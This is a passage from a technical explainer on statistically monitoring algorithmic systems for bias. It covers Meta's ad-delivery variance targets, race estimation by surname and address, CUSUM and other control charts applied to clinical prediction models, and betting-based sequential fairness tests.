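If women are half of the eligible audience but get 42% of the impressions, the variance is 8%, because 8% of the impressions would have to shift from men to women to match the eligible audience.

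Unlike most of the continuous methods in the research literature, Meta's system has run on live decisions. But it corrects gaps without testing whether they are statistically significant, so it has no null hypothesis and no false alarm rate. When chance makes an ad's delivery look skewed, the system adjusts the delivery slightly and measures again, which presumably does much less harm than a false accusation would.

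### Meta's targets and results

The settlement also set targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. Meta reported its coverage every four months. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checked the figures. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions and combines figures from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its 2024 report of the same name.

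| Measure | Target, early 2023 | Result | Target, early 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta met every target in both periods, including the separate targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. But about one in six of the larger ads in early 2024 had a variance above 10% for estimated race.

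The targets make no explicit allowance for chance. If the eligible audience is half women and each impression is equally likely to go to a man or a woman, an ad with 300 impressions still exceeds the 5% limit about 7% of the time. An ad with 1,000 impressions almost never does.

Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point, but they started from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, which weakens the evidence. Guidehouse had no records of individual users, so it created synthetic users and ads to test Meta's calculations.

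A perfect match could also hide unequal access to the ads. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, notes that showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero. Meta could also meet the targets by showing an ad less to the group that sees it most, without showing it more to anyone else. And coverage counts every ad equally, so a company could focus on correcting small ads and leave the largest ones skewed. Ebadolahi does not show that Meta exploited these flaws in the targets.

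According to the Justice Department, court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. Its case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. It is unclear what happened when the term ended, and neither side seems to have announced whether the system is still running. In July 2026, Meta changed its audience settings for housing, employment and financial ads, according to its *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026), but those settings concern the audience an advertiser chooses, not how Meta delivers the ad within it.

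### Estimating race from surname and address

Both companies estimated race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and Black people are three times as likely as White people to live in the applicant's neighborhood. Multiplying each share by its relative likelihood gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and neighborhood are unrelated.

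If an applicant had a 67% estimated probability of being Black and a 33% probability of being White, Relman Colfax would count them as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a White one. Meta would count the person as Black, because it assigns a race whenever one probability is above 50%. A higher cut-off makes the labels more accurate but leaves more people unlabeled. Some groups are hard to identify with both methods, and Relman Colfax did not test for disparities affecting Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates were too unreliable.

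Labeling errors often shrink a gap. In an invented example, a lender approves 44% of 1,000 Black applicants and 50% of 1,000 White applicants. The true impact ratio is 0.88, low enough to trigger a search under Upstart's threshold. But an analyst mislabels 200 people in each group, regardless of who was approved.

| Label | Black applicants | White applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
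| Black | 800 | 200 | 352 + 100 = 452 | 45.2% |
| White | 200 | 800 | 88 + 400 = 488 | 48.8% |

The measured ratio is 0.93, so there is no search. In general, if a is the share of people labeled Black who are Black, and b is the share of people labeled White who are White, then

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap.

Here that is 0.6 × 6, or 3.6 percentage points.

Errors can also enlarge a gap when they are related to the decision. Suppose that, among the same 2,000 people, half of the Black applicants live in mostly Black neighborhoods and have an approval rate of 38%, while the other half live elsewhere and have a rate of 50%. If the analyst labels only the first half as Black and everyone else as White, the measured ratio is 0.38 / 0.50, or 0.76, although the true ratio is still 0.88.

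Relman Colfax counted people fractionally, using their estimated probabilities of belonging to each race. This avoids a cut-off but can miss racial gaps in approval rates among people with the same surname and neighborhood, because they all get the same probabilities. If such a set of people is half Black and half White, and the lender approves 40% of the Black applicants and 50% of the White ones, the method estimates a 45% approval rate for both groups.

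An analyst who knows the true race of a representative sample can estimate a and b and divide the measured gap by a + b − 1. In the table's example, dividing 3.6 by 0.6 gives the true gap of 6 points. The correction magnifies random error, so the analyst needs about 2.8 times as many applicants for the same precision. It also fails if the labeling errors are related to approval, as in the neighborhood example.

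Analysts can calculate bounds without any such assumption. Suppose a set of 100 applicants includes 80 Black people, and the lender approves 45 of the 100. Only 20 applicants are not Black, so between 25 and 45 of those approved are Black, and the Black approval rate is between 31% and 56%. Analysts can combine such ranges across all surnames and neighborhoods, but the combined range is often too wide to show whether a ratio is below 0.90.

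For repeated monitoring, changes in the errors in race estimates matter as much as the size of those errors. If a lender starts advertising in more integrated neighborhoods, its race estimates may become less accurate, and the measured gap may shrink even though the model treats everyone as it did before. Anytime-valid tests don't protect against this, because their guarantee covers errors due to chance, not mislabeled data.

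The random noise that Meta adds to its race totals to protect privacy is another source of error. The variance cannot be negative, so when two audiences have the same makeup, noise can only make them look different. In Guidehouse's 2023 test on synthetic data, noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. One ad's measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across 30 runs on identical data. Noise therefore tends to make Meta's results look worse than they are, which is the opposite of the effect of random labeling errors.

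### What repeated checks added and what they cost

A single audit of Upstart in early 2021 would have found the low ratio for Black applicants, but it could not have shown that the ratio was still below 0.90 a year later or that the ratio for Hispanic applicants had become unfavorable. At Meta, repeated checks allowed the targets to rise in stages. While following up on Guidehouse's synthetic tests, Meta also discovered that its software sometimes drew too small a sample of an ad's eligible audience. It fixed the software in January 2024, and Guidehouse confirmed in the next review that the replacement worked.

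The Upstart monitorship lasted more than three years and involved Relman Colfax, along with a machine-learning consultancy and a statistical consultant. Relman Colfax found that the safeguards for Upstart's confidential information made testing far more laborious than it would have been inside the company or at a regulator. The public reports still omit many results. The Meta review ran on a regular schedule, but Guidehouse did not issue its report on January to April 2024 until 28 June, so almost six months could have passed before anyone outside Meta learned of a fault that began on 1 January.

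## Control charts for bias in clinical models

The reviews of Upstart and Meta judged each period's figures separately, so a gap that grew slowly could stay within the limits for a long time. Some control charts instead add up evidence from one period to the next. Researchers have tried these charts as fairness monitors mostly on medical models. There is also good evidence that the fairness of medical models can change after launch.

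### Ten years of surgical predictions

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities between 2013 and 2023. The researchers trained three models on records from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They based their work on a risk calculator that American surgeons have used for more than ten years. They then ran the models on all the later operations and compared each quarter's results for women and men, and for Black and White patients. The study used only past records, so no surgeon acted on the predictions.

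In the 2013 data, all three models classified women more accurately than men, by 9 to 12.5 percentage points, and the gap widened in every model over the next decade. But the pneumonia model caught a smaller share of the women who later developed pneumonia than of the men, by 18 points, and the readmission model had a similar gap of 14 points. Complications were rarer among women, so a model that seldom flags women is usually right about them but misses more of those who do fall ill.

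For race, the clearest drift was in the pneumonia model. Its accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but further for Black patients. Accuracy had started 1.3 points higher for Black patients, so the gap presumably reversed before it widened.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about five in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 5% fall ill. The gap in the pneumonia model's calibration between men and women shrank only because calibration got worse for men while staying steady for women.

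Davis and colleagues show the size of these changes over time only in graphs. They report in the text which trends were significant at the 1% level. They did not correct for the number of trends they tested, and they call the study exploratory.

The study also examined whether ordinary maintenance keeps a model fair. Software monitored each model's calibration across all patients and recalibrated the model when calibration deteriorated. The effect on the accuracy gap between women and men varied.

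| Model | Recalibrations, 2014–2023 | Accuracy gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 6 | Returned close to its original size |
| Mortality | 2 | Grew less than without updates |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Grew as much as without updates |

Recalibrating the pneumonia model improved accuracy for Black and White patients but did not close the gap that had opened between them. It also improved calibration more for men than for women, which undid the narrowing described above. Men made up 91% of the cases, so an update fitted to the whole population mostly reflects their data.

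### How the charts work

Walter Shewhart introduced control charts in the 1920s. His p-chart tracks a proportion, such as the share of a group's true cases that a model misses. If the usual proportion is p and each reading covers n cases, the chart has its center line at p and its limits at

p ± 3√( p(1 − p)/n ).

Suppose a model usually misses 20% of the patients in one group who develop a complication, and the group has 100 such patients a month. One standard deviation is then 4 percentage points, so limits three standard deviations from the usual rate are 8% and 32%. If the readings follow a bell curve, a false alarm at the upper limit happens about once in 740 months. But the chart is slow to detect small changes. If the miss rate rises to 24%, an alarm takes 44 months on average, because the chart uses only one month's data at a time.

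The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart uses older readings too. Let x be a month's distance from the baseline in standard deviations, so that a miss rate of 24% gives x = 1. The chart plots

E_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)E_(t−1).

With λ = 0.2, the newest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. The limits are ±3√(λ/(2 − λ)), which is ±1 here. With λ = 1, the EWMA becomes a Shewhart chart.

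A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the deviations themselves:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k),

with an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k from every reading makes the sum tend back to zero when nothing has changed. The maximum keeps the sum from going below zero, because otherwise a long run of good months would build up a credit that delays the next alarm. The table follows the same group for eight months, with k = 0.5 and h = 4.

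| Month | Missed out of 100 | x | EWMA (limit 1.0) | CUSUM (threshold 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 19 | −0.25 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 27 | 1.75 | 0.61 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 26 | 1.50 | 0.85 | 3.25 |
| 8 | 26 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 4.25 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in month 8, when the EWMA is just short of its limit. No monthly value comes near the Shewhart limit of 32.

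A fairness monitor usually charts the gap between two groups' miss rates, because a rising miss rate in one group is not a disparity if everyone's is rising. The gap is noisier than either rate. With 100 cases in each group, its standard deviation is 5.7 percentage points, compared with 4 for each rate alone.

### Choosing k and h

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. These are the approximate figures for a CUSUM with k = 0.5, assuming independent readings that follow a bell curve.

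| h | Average run length, in readings | Average delay after a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 |

Each extra unit of h nearly triples the average run length and adds only two readings to the delay. This favorable tradeoff is the main reason to prefer a CUSUM for detecting small, lasting changes.

The best k depends on the size of the change that matters, and the usual choice is half that size, measured in standard deviations. The next table shows average delays for charts with the same average run length, about 740 readings.

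| Chart | Rise of 0.5 | Rise of 1 | Rise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, upper limit at 3 | 161 | 44 | 6 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8.0 | 29 | 11 | 5 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4.8 | 35 | 10 | 4 |
| CUSUM, k = 1, h = 2.5 | 70 | 14 | 3 |

Changes take longer to detect in small groups. If the group above had 25 cases a month instead of 100, its standard deviation would be 8 points, and a rise from 20% to 24% would be only half a standard deviation. Even with k adjusted accordingly, a chart with an average run length of 335 months would take about 23 months to detect the rise, compared with about eight for the larger group.

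### Wald's test and the CUSUM

The CUSUM is closely related to the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's test compares two hypotheses, for example that the miss rate is at its baseline and that it has risen by δ standard deviations. After each reading, the analyst calculates how much more likely the data are under the second hypothesis than under the first. On a logarithmic scale, each bell-shaped reading adds

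δ(x − δ/2)

to the total. The analyst concludes that the rate has risen if the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and that it has not if the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the chance of a false alarm and β the chance of missing a real rise.

Apart from the factor δ, these steps are the same as the CUSUM's with k = δ/2. A CUSUM is in effect a Wald test that restarts from zero whenever the evidence favors "no change". With α = 5%, β = 20% and δ = 1, the upper boundary is ln 16, or 2.77. A single Wald test with that boundary raises a false alarm at most about 5% of the time. Because a CUSUM keeps restarting, one with h = 2.77 raises a false alarm about every 90 readings.

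Restarts let the CUSUM detect a rise in the miss rate quickly. Without them, and without a lower boundary, the total would fall by half a unit per reading while nothing was wrong, reaching about −50 after 100 readings. If the miss rate then rose by one standard deviation, the total would need roughly another 100 readings to get back to zero.

### KAISEN

The most direct test of a CUSUM on fairness gaps is *KAISEN*, a July 2026 preprint by Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, who are at MIT and two high schools. *KAISEN* uses only synthetic patients. It simulates 16 prediction tasks, such as sepsis and stroke, with three random populations for each, for a total of 48 runs. Each run has 40 windows of 1,200 patients.

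The chart compared patients who had Medicaid or no insurance with commercially insured patients. It tracked the larger of two gaps between the groups, either in the share of sick patients the model caught or in the share of healthy patients it wrongly flagged. The first eight windows supplied the baseline. From window 20, the simulation lowered the disadvantaged group's scores so that the model missed more of its sick patients. Roy and colleagues tried three thresholds, each a multiple of the baseline's standard deviation.

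| h, in standard deviations | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Mean delay, in windows | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | Average run length, in windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.46 | 59 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.50 | 27 | 5 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.87 | 11 | 3 | 52 |

At the middle setting, the model scored about 3,000 more patients on average before the alarm. That average excludes the eight shifts the chart never detected. If each is counted as a delay of 20 windows, the number left in the run, the mean delay rises to more than five windows.

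The average run lengths need even more caution. They match the total number of uneventful windows (576) divided by the number of false alarms. No run had more than 12 such windows, so an average of 52 is an extrapolation. The alarms also came in clusters. At the middle setting, five of the 48 runs produced all 27 alarms, so an average of 21 windows describes hardly any of the runs.

The errors depended much more on the simulated population than on the disease. All 27 false alarms came from runs with one random seed, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from runs with another. The second seed had the noisiest baseline, so the rule for setting h gave it the highest threshold.

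The short baseline probably explains many of the false alarms. An average of eight windows is typically off by 0.35 standard deviations, while the allowance k was only about 0.1. If the estimated baseline is too low by that much, the CUSUM climbs by about 0.25 standard deviations per window even when nothing has changed, and eventually crosses almost any threshold. Roy and colleagues recommend no default threshold. They advise hospitals to choose an average run length in advance, calibrate the chart on their own patients, and recalibrate it when the population changes.

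### Breast imaging in simulated batches

*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025), also a preprint, used real mammograms but an artificial sequence of patients. The researchers trained a model on images from about 20,000 people. It caught 68% of suspicious or malignant cases overall, but 51% among White patients aged 80 and over. It also seemed to do worse for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, but that estimate was unreliable because there were only 67 positive images from this group.

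The monitoring test used 200 batches of 1,000 images drawn at random with replacement, with one group's share of each batch raised by 30 percentage points after batch 100. A CUSUM tracked the model's overall sensitivity, the share of positive cases it caught, with h at four standard deviations and k chosen from eleven candidate values. When the added images came from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, the chart raised one false alarm and detected the change after one batch. When they came from patients aged 80 and over, it raised four false alarms and detected the change after two batches.

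These are short delays for a very large change. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients appeared in less than 1% of the original images, and few clinics would see such a group grow to nearly a third of their patients overnight.

The chart also tracks overall sensitivity rather than fairness. It moves when a clinic sees more patients from a group for whom the model already works badly, even if the model treats each patient as before. But it would barely move if the model got worse for a small group. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients account for 0.9% of the positive images, so if the model missed every cancer in that group, overall sensitivity would fall by less than one percentage point. To detect that failure, a hospital has to chart the group separately, and detection will be slow because the group has few cases.

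### Thirteen kinds of bias at a simulated bank

*Towards Fair ML* (Kruyt, 2023), a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, compares more methods than either preprint, but on a banking example rather than a medical one. Kruyt generated predictions directly, without a model, to simulate a bank's software for spotting fraudulent account applications. The software wrongly flagged 5% of honest younger applicants throughout. In one setting, the rate for honest older applicants was also 5%. In the other twelve, it rose to between 7.5% and 12.5%, gradually or suddenly, starting early, halfway or late in a sequence of 10,000 applications.

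The control charts took one reading from every 50 applications. The thesis also tests the sequential t-test, a version of Wald's test for data with an unknown standard deviation, and a sequential Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no gap" with how well they fit a range of possible gaps. The table shows the results for false flags when the rate for older applicants stayed at 5% and when it suddenly doubled.

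| Method | False alarm in an unbiased run | Alarm after bias began halfway | Alarm after bias began late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 60% | 79% | 52% |
| EWMA | 79% | 94% | 71% |
| CUSUM | 61% | 98% | 73% |
| Sequential t-test | 21% | 93% | 26% |
| Sequential Bayes factor | 0 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |

Kruyt's thesis puts the CUSUM's false alarms at 44% in the text but 61% in the results table. Kruyt favors the CUSUM, the t-test and the Bayes factor, and suggests combining them into one risk score, but the evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks.

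The comparison is hard on the charts because it counts a run as a failure if it contains any false alarm, and control charts allow for occasional ones. Even under ideal conditions, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 would raise at least one in about 45% of runs of 200 readings. The readings here were also far from a bell curve. Each covered about a dozen honest older applicants, of whom the software wrongly flagged fewer than one on average, and a chance cluster of two or three could look like a large gap. (E-detectors, a newer kind of chart, can guarantee an average run length without assuming a bell curve.)

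To make the CUSUM more reliable, Kruyt declared bias only at a run's fourteenth alarm, which removed almost 80% of the false positives and 6% of the true positives. But he acknowledges that he chose fourteen after seeing the results, which a bank could not do with its future applicants. Under this rule, the CUSUM and the t-test together detected about two-thirds of the biased runs. In most of the runs they missed, the bias started late, when only 1,500 applications remained.

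Kruyt used lenient settings for the t-test, with α = 5% and a power of only 10%. The boundary (1 − β)/α was therefore 2, so the test raised an alarm as soon as the data were twice as likely under bias as under fairness. A boundary of 2 guarantees only that at most half of all fair systems ever trigger an alarm. The test's weak results for late bias are to be expected, because it never restarts.

The Bayes factor has the best record, but it also has the least evidence behind it because it was so slow to compute that Kruyt ran it only five times per setting instead of 100. Five unbiased runs without a false alarm are compatible with an actual false alarm rate as high as 45%.

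### When the assumptions fail

The run lengths in the tables above depend on a known baseline. KAISEN shows what a poor estimate of the baseline does to a chart, but a good estimate can also go out of date. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and attempts. During its first year, about one in 19 flagged patients was a true case. In February 2021 this abruptly fell to one in 136, because the medical center had begun applying the model to a much broader set of patients. In the original population, the figure was still one in 22. A chart would have been correct to raise an alarm, but the alarm would not have meant that the model was faulty.

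The charts also assume that the readings are equally noisy. Women's share of the VA operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5% over the decade, so each quarter's figures for women gradually became more precise. A hospital can adjust for this by calculating each reading's standard deviation from the number of patients it covers. It is harder to allow for unpredictable disruption such as the early months of the pandemic, when rates of all three surgical outcomes were abnormal.

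Another problem is that the readings are not independent, because some patients had more than one operation. The 1.74 million operations involved only about 1.04 million patients. The pneumonia model's accuracy also rose and fell with the seasons, even though the model accounted for the month of surgery. When one high reading makes the next more likely to be high, a CUSUM still adds them up as if they were independent evidence. A correlation of just 0.25 between successive readings cuts the average run length of the chart with k = 0.5 and h = 4 from 335 readings to fewer than 100.

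Waiting for outcomes delays detection further, by a month for a 30-day outcome and perhaps by far more for a missed cancer. Outcomes can also mislead if doctors act on a prediction and prevent the predicted event, so some researchers correct their charts for treatment effects.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of monitoring methods, suggests comparing a model's current predictions with its earlier ones as an alternative when outcomes aren't known. This is faster, but a hospital that sees more high scores in one group can't tell from the scores alone whether the patients are sicker or the model has got worse. The signal may also be weaker. When Kruyt replaced false flags with the overall share of applicants flagged, the t-test's detection rate for a sudden bias halfway through fell from 93% to 32%.

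### A biased baseline

Even when all its assumptions hold, a control chart detects changes in unfairness and can miss unfairness that was already there. In KAISEN, the average gap during the baseline period was about 20 percentage points because the simulation gave the disadvantaged group worse predictions from the start. The chart used that gap as its reference level and tested only for increases. If a hospital launches an unfair model and centers its chart on the first few months, the readings could stay within the limits for years.

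One solution is to center the chart on a tolerance instead of the past average. Suppose the gap is steady at 20 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and the hospital tolerates a gap of 5 points. Each reading is then about three standard deviations above the center. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the CUSUM goes from 0 to 2.5 to 5 and raises an alarm at the second reading. If the same chart were centered on the past average of 20 points, it would raise only false alarms, about once in 335 readings.

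Choosing the tolerance takes clinical judgment because some gaps are expected, such as a difference in accuracy when one group falls ill less often. In Davis and colleagues' surgical data, a chart that tolerated a 5-point gap in accuracy would probably have raised an alarm for all three models within the first year. A hospital also needs to chart each group's results, since a gap can close because the model gets worse for the group it served better, as happened when the pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men.

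## A betting test on credit, census and insurance data

The run lengths of an ordinary control chart depend on readings that follow a bell curve around a known baseline. Chugg and colleagues designed a fairness test that requires neither a bell curve nor a known baseline. It tracks the winnings of an imaginary bettor who gambles that the system is unfair. The test compares two groups with each other instead of with the past, and it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

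### The bet

The bettor starts with a stake of 1. In each round, the auditor takes one new decision from each of two groups and writes Y⁰ and Y¹ for the results, with 1 for a favorable decision and 0 for an unfavorable one. Before seeing them, the bettor picks a number λ between −½ and ½. The round then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ(Y⁰ − Y¹).

A positive λ is a bet that group 0 does better. With λ = 0.5, the running total of wealth, called the wealth process, grows by half if only the applicant from group 0 succeeds, falls by half if only the applicant from group 1 does, and stays the same if both get the same decision.

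If the two groups have the same selection rate, Y⁰ − Y¹ averages zero, so the multiplier averages 1 whatever λ is. The bettor chooses λ using only earlier decisions, so no strategy makes wealth grow on average.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a limit on false alarms. Suppose the bettor plans to quit on reaching 20. The game is fair, so the average wealth on quitting can't exceed 1. If more than 5% of such games reached 20, those games alone would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1. In general, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An auditor who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20.

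The argument doesn't require constant selection rates. If a recession halves the approval rate in both groups, the difference still averages zero. But the difference must average zero given everything that came before, and repeat applications can break this condition because the bettor can often predict the result for someone the software rejected yesterday. Pairs should also come from the same job or loan product, or the bettor can win simply because the two groups apply for different things.

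### How the bettor chooses λ

Any rule for choosing λ keeps the false alarm guarantee, but a poor one makes the test slow. Suppose the true selection rates are 50% and 35%. A bettor who knew these rates would always bet 0.3, which makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. With a constant bet of 0.5, wealth would grow at less than half that rate because the losses would be too large.

The auditor doesn't know the rates, so Chugg and colleagues use Online Newton Step, an algorithm that learns from each round and aims to do nearly as well as the best constant bet in hindsight. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, give the update for a related test. With d for the difference Y⁰ − Y¹, it is

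z_t = d_t / (1 + λ_t d_t)

λ_(t+1) = λ_t + 2.22 × z_t / (1 + z₁² + … + z_t²),

where 2.22 is 2/(2 − ln 3). Chugg and colleagues cut the result off at −½ and ½. The quantity z measures how much faster the logarithm of wealth would have grown if the last bet had been slightly larger. The denominator grows with experience, so later rounds move the bet less.

Here are six invented rounds, with λ starting at zero.

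| Round | Group 0 | Group 1 | Bet λ | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected | Rejected | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Selected | Selected | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Selected | Rejected | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | Rejected | Selected | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Selected | Rejected | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 6 | Selected | Rejected | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.70 |

After round 1, z is 1 and the formula gives λ = 2.22/2 = 1.11, which the rule cuts to 0.5. In round 4 the bet loses, so z is −1/0.5 = −2. The denominator is 6.44, and λ falls by 0.69 to −0.19, so the bettor bets in the wrong direction in round 5.

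Group 0 did better in four of the five rounds with unequal results, yet the bettor has lost money. A constant bet of 0.5 would have brought the total to 2.53. The algorithm changes its bets too much when it has little data, which costs the bettor some money at the start of every audit.

### How long the test takes

If the gap between the two rates is Δ, the expected number of rounds before the alarm is at most of order

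(1/Δ²) × log(1/(αΔ²)).

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the detection time. A stricter false alarm level adds much less time, because α appears only inside the logarithm. No test with the same guarantee can be much faster in the worst case, because the known lower limit on detection time differs from this formula only by a factor of about log(1/Δ²).

The formula omits a constant, so it is useful for comparing audits but can't predict how long one will take. With selection rates of 50% and 35%, a bettor who knew the rates would typically reach a wealth of 20 after about 130 pairs. The minimum wealth that Chugg and colleagues prove for Online Newton Step reaches 20 after about 1,070 pairs, if the data keep exactly to their averages. The constants in their proof of the expected time give about 43,000 pairs. The real figure is presumably between 130 and 1,070.

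An auditor who runs out of data before raising an alarm can draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and raise the alarm if wealth is at least U/α. At the 5% level, final wealth of 8 would lead to an alarm 40% of the time. The overall false alarm limit still holds, provided the auditor does this only once and collects no more data. But two auditors with identical records could reach opposite verdicts, which makes the step a poor choice for evidence in court.

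### Tolerances, uneven arrivals and skewed samples

To allow a tolerance ε, Chugg and colleagues split the stake between two bets, one for each direction of the gap. The multipliers are

1 + λ(Y⁰ − Y¹ − ε) and 1 + λ(Y¹ − Y⁰ − ε),

and the auditor raises the alarm when either half, counted as starting from 1, reaches 2/α, or 40 at the 5% level. The expected time now depends on 1/(Δ − ε)², so the test becomes very slow when the true gap is barely above the tolerance.

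This part of the paper contains a mistake. It lets λ range from −½ to ½, as before, but the proof works only if λ is never negative. With a perfectly fair system and a tolerance of 0.05, a bet of −0.5 multiplies wealth by 1.025 on average, so wealth keeps growing and the test eventually flags the system as unfair. The auditor can easily fix this by limiting λ to values between 0 and ½. Dai and colleagues, whose test is also one-sided, allow no negative bets.

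With that repair, the same approach can test the four-fifths rule directly. If group 0 is the most-selected group, the multiplier is 1 + λ(0.8Y⁰ − Y¹), which averages at most 1 whenever the impact ratio is 0.8 or more. This test needs much more data than a test for exact equality. With selection rates of 50% and 35%, the impact ratio is 0.70, and even a bettor who knew the rates would need about 940 pairs, compared with 130 for the equality test.

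Decisions rarely arrive in pairs, so when one group has more applicants, the auditor waits for a new decision from the smaller group and bets on the average of the decisions accumulated in the larger one. Averages are less noisy than single decisions, which helps a little. But the expected time is measured in bets, and a group with 20 applicants a month allows at most 20 bets a month. The auditor can check often without penalty, but evidence about a small group still accumulates slowly. With more than two groups, the auditor can run several bets at once and raise the threshold, or merge their winnings as *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) proposes.

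An auditor may also have to use data collected for another purpose. The auditor then weights each decision by how common that kind of person is in the population, divided by how likely the sample was to include them. If a region has 25% of the population but supplies 5% of the sample, its people get a weight of 5. Large weights could make wealth negative, so the auditor divides every bet by twice the largest weight, here 10. The limit on the expected time grows with the square of that factor, or about a hundredfold. An auditor who knows the population only roughly can adjust the bet for the largest possible error, but this slows the test further.

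### The experiments

Chugg and colleagues trained models on three existing datasets and fed the predictions to the test one round at a time. All three models violated equal opportunity.

| Dataset | Model | Groups compared | Gap in average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults | Random forest | With and without university education | 0.034 |
| US census, public insurance coverage | Random forest | With and without vision problems | 0.09 |
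| Health insurance (synthetic) | Logistic regression | Men and women | 0.061 |

The paper's main text gives the census gap as about 1.1, but two averages between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so the table uses the figure from the appendix. To measure false alarms, the researchers also made fair models by adding the gap to every prediction for the group with the lower average.

The researchers compared the betting test with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the real one. A permutation test is designed for a single look at the data, but they applied it to each new batch in two ways. One version used the full level α every time, with no correction for repeated testing. The other used α/2 for the first batch, α/4 for the second and α/2^j for batch j, so that the levels add up to no more than α.

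The researchers repeated each test 300 times at false alarm levels between 1% and 10%. The uncorrected permutation test occasionally detected the unfair model sooner than the betting test, but only in settings where it also flagged a fair model as unfair more than half the time. The corrected permutation test was generally slower than the betting test. The betting test's false alarm rate stayed within the set level throughout, and the test was almost always the fastest at any given rate of false alarms.

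In another experiment on the census data, the model was fair for 400 rounds and then became unfair. Every method took longer, and betting again did better than the corrected permutation test. In quite a few cases, the corrected test also raised false alarms in more than 10% of runs, the highest level the researchers had set. A permutation test assumes that the order of the data carries no information, which is false when the model changes, whereas the betting test requires only equal averages.

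The insurance experiment tested the weights. The most skewed sampling plan drew 70% of people from the Southwest and only 5% from the Northeast. Under this plan, the betting test raised alarms later than it did with an even sample, but still sooner than the permutation tests did with even samples. Skewed sampling may therefore delay detection much less in practice than the theoretical limit suggests.

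These results are a good argument against repeating a one-look test, but they don't show that betting is the best sequential method. The correction was harsh, since at an overall level of 5% it tests the tenth batch at 0.005%. If the level for batch j had shrunk in proportion to 1/j², the tenth batch would have been tested at 0.03%, about six times as high. The researchers also deliberately left out other sequential tests, so the results include no comparison with a CUSUM.

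Dai and colleagues compared sequential tests on historical reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. They tested whether any demographic group sent in more than twice its expected share of reports, using 100 random reorderings of the data. The betting test raised an alarm by the hundredth report in about 80 of the reorderings, while a simpler sequential test with an equally strict false alarm guarantee did so in about 20. A third test did so in all 100, but its false alarm guarantee is only approximate.

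### When the gap begins late

Chugg and colleagues state that their test handles drift without modification. If the gap begins in round n, they give the expected time of the alarm as at most of order

n + (1/Δ²) × log(1/(αΔ²)).

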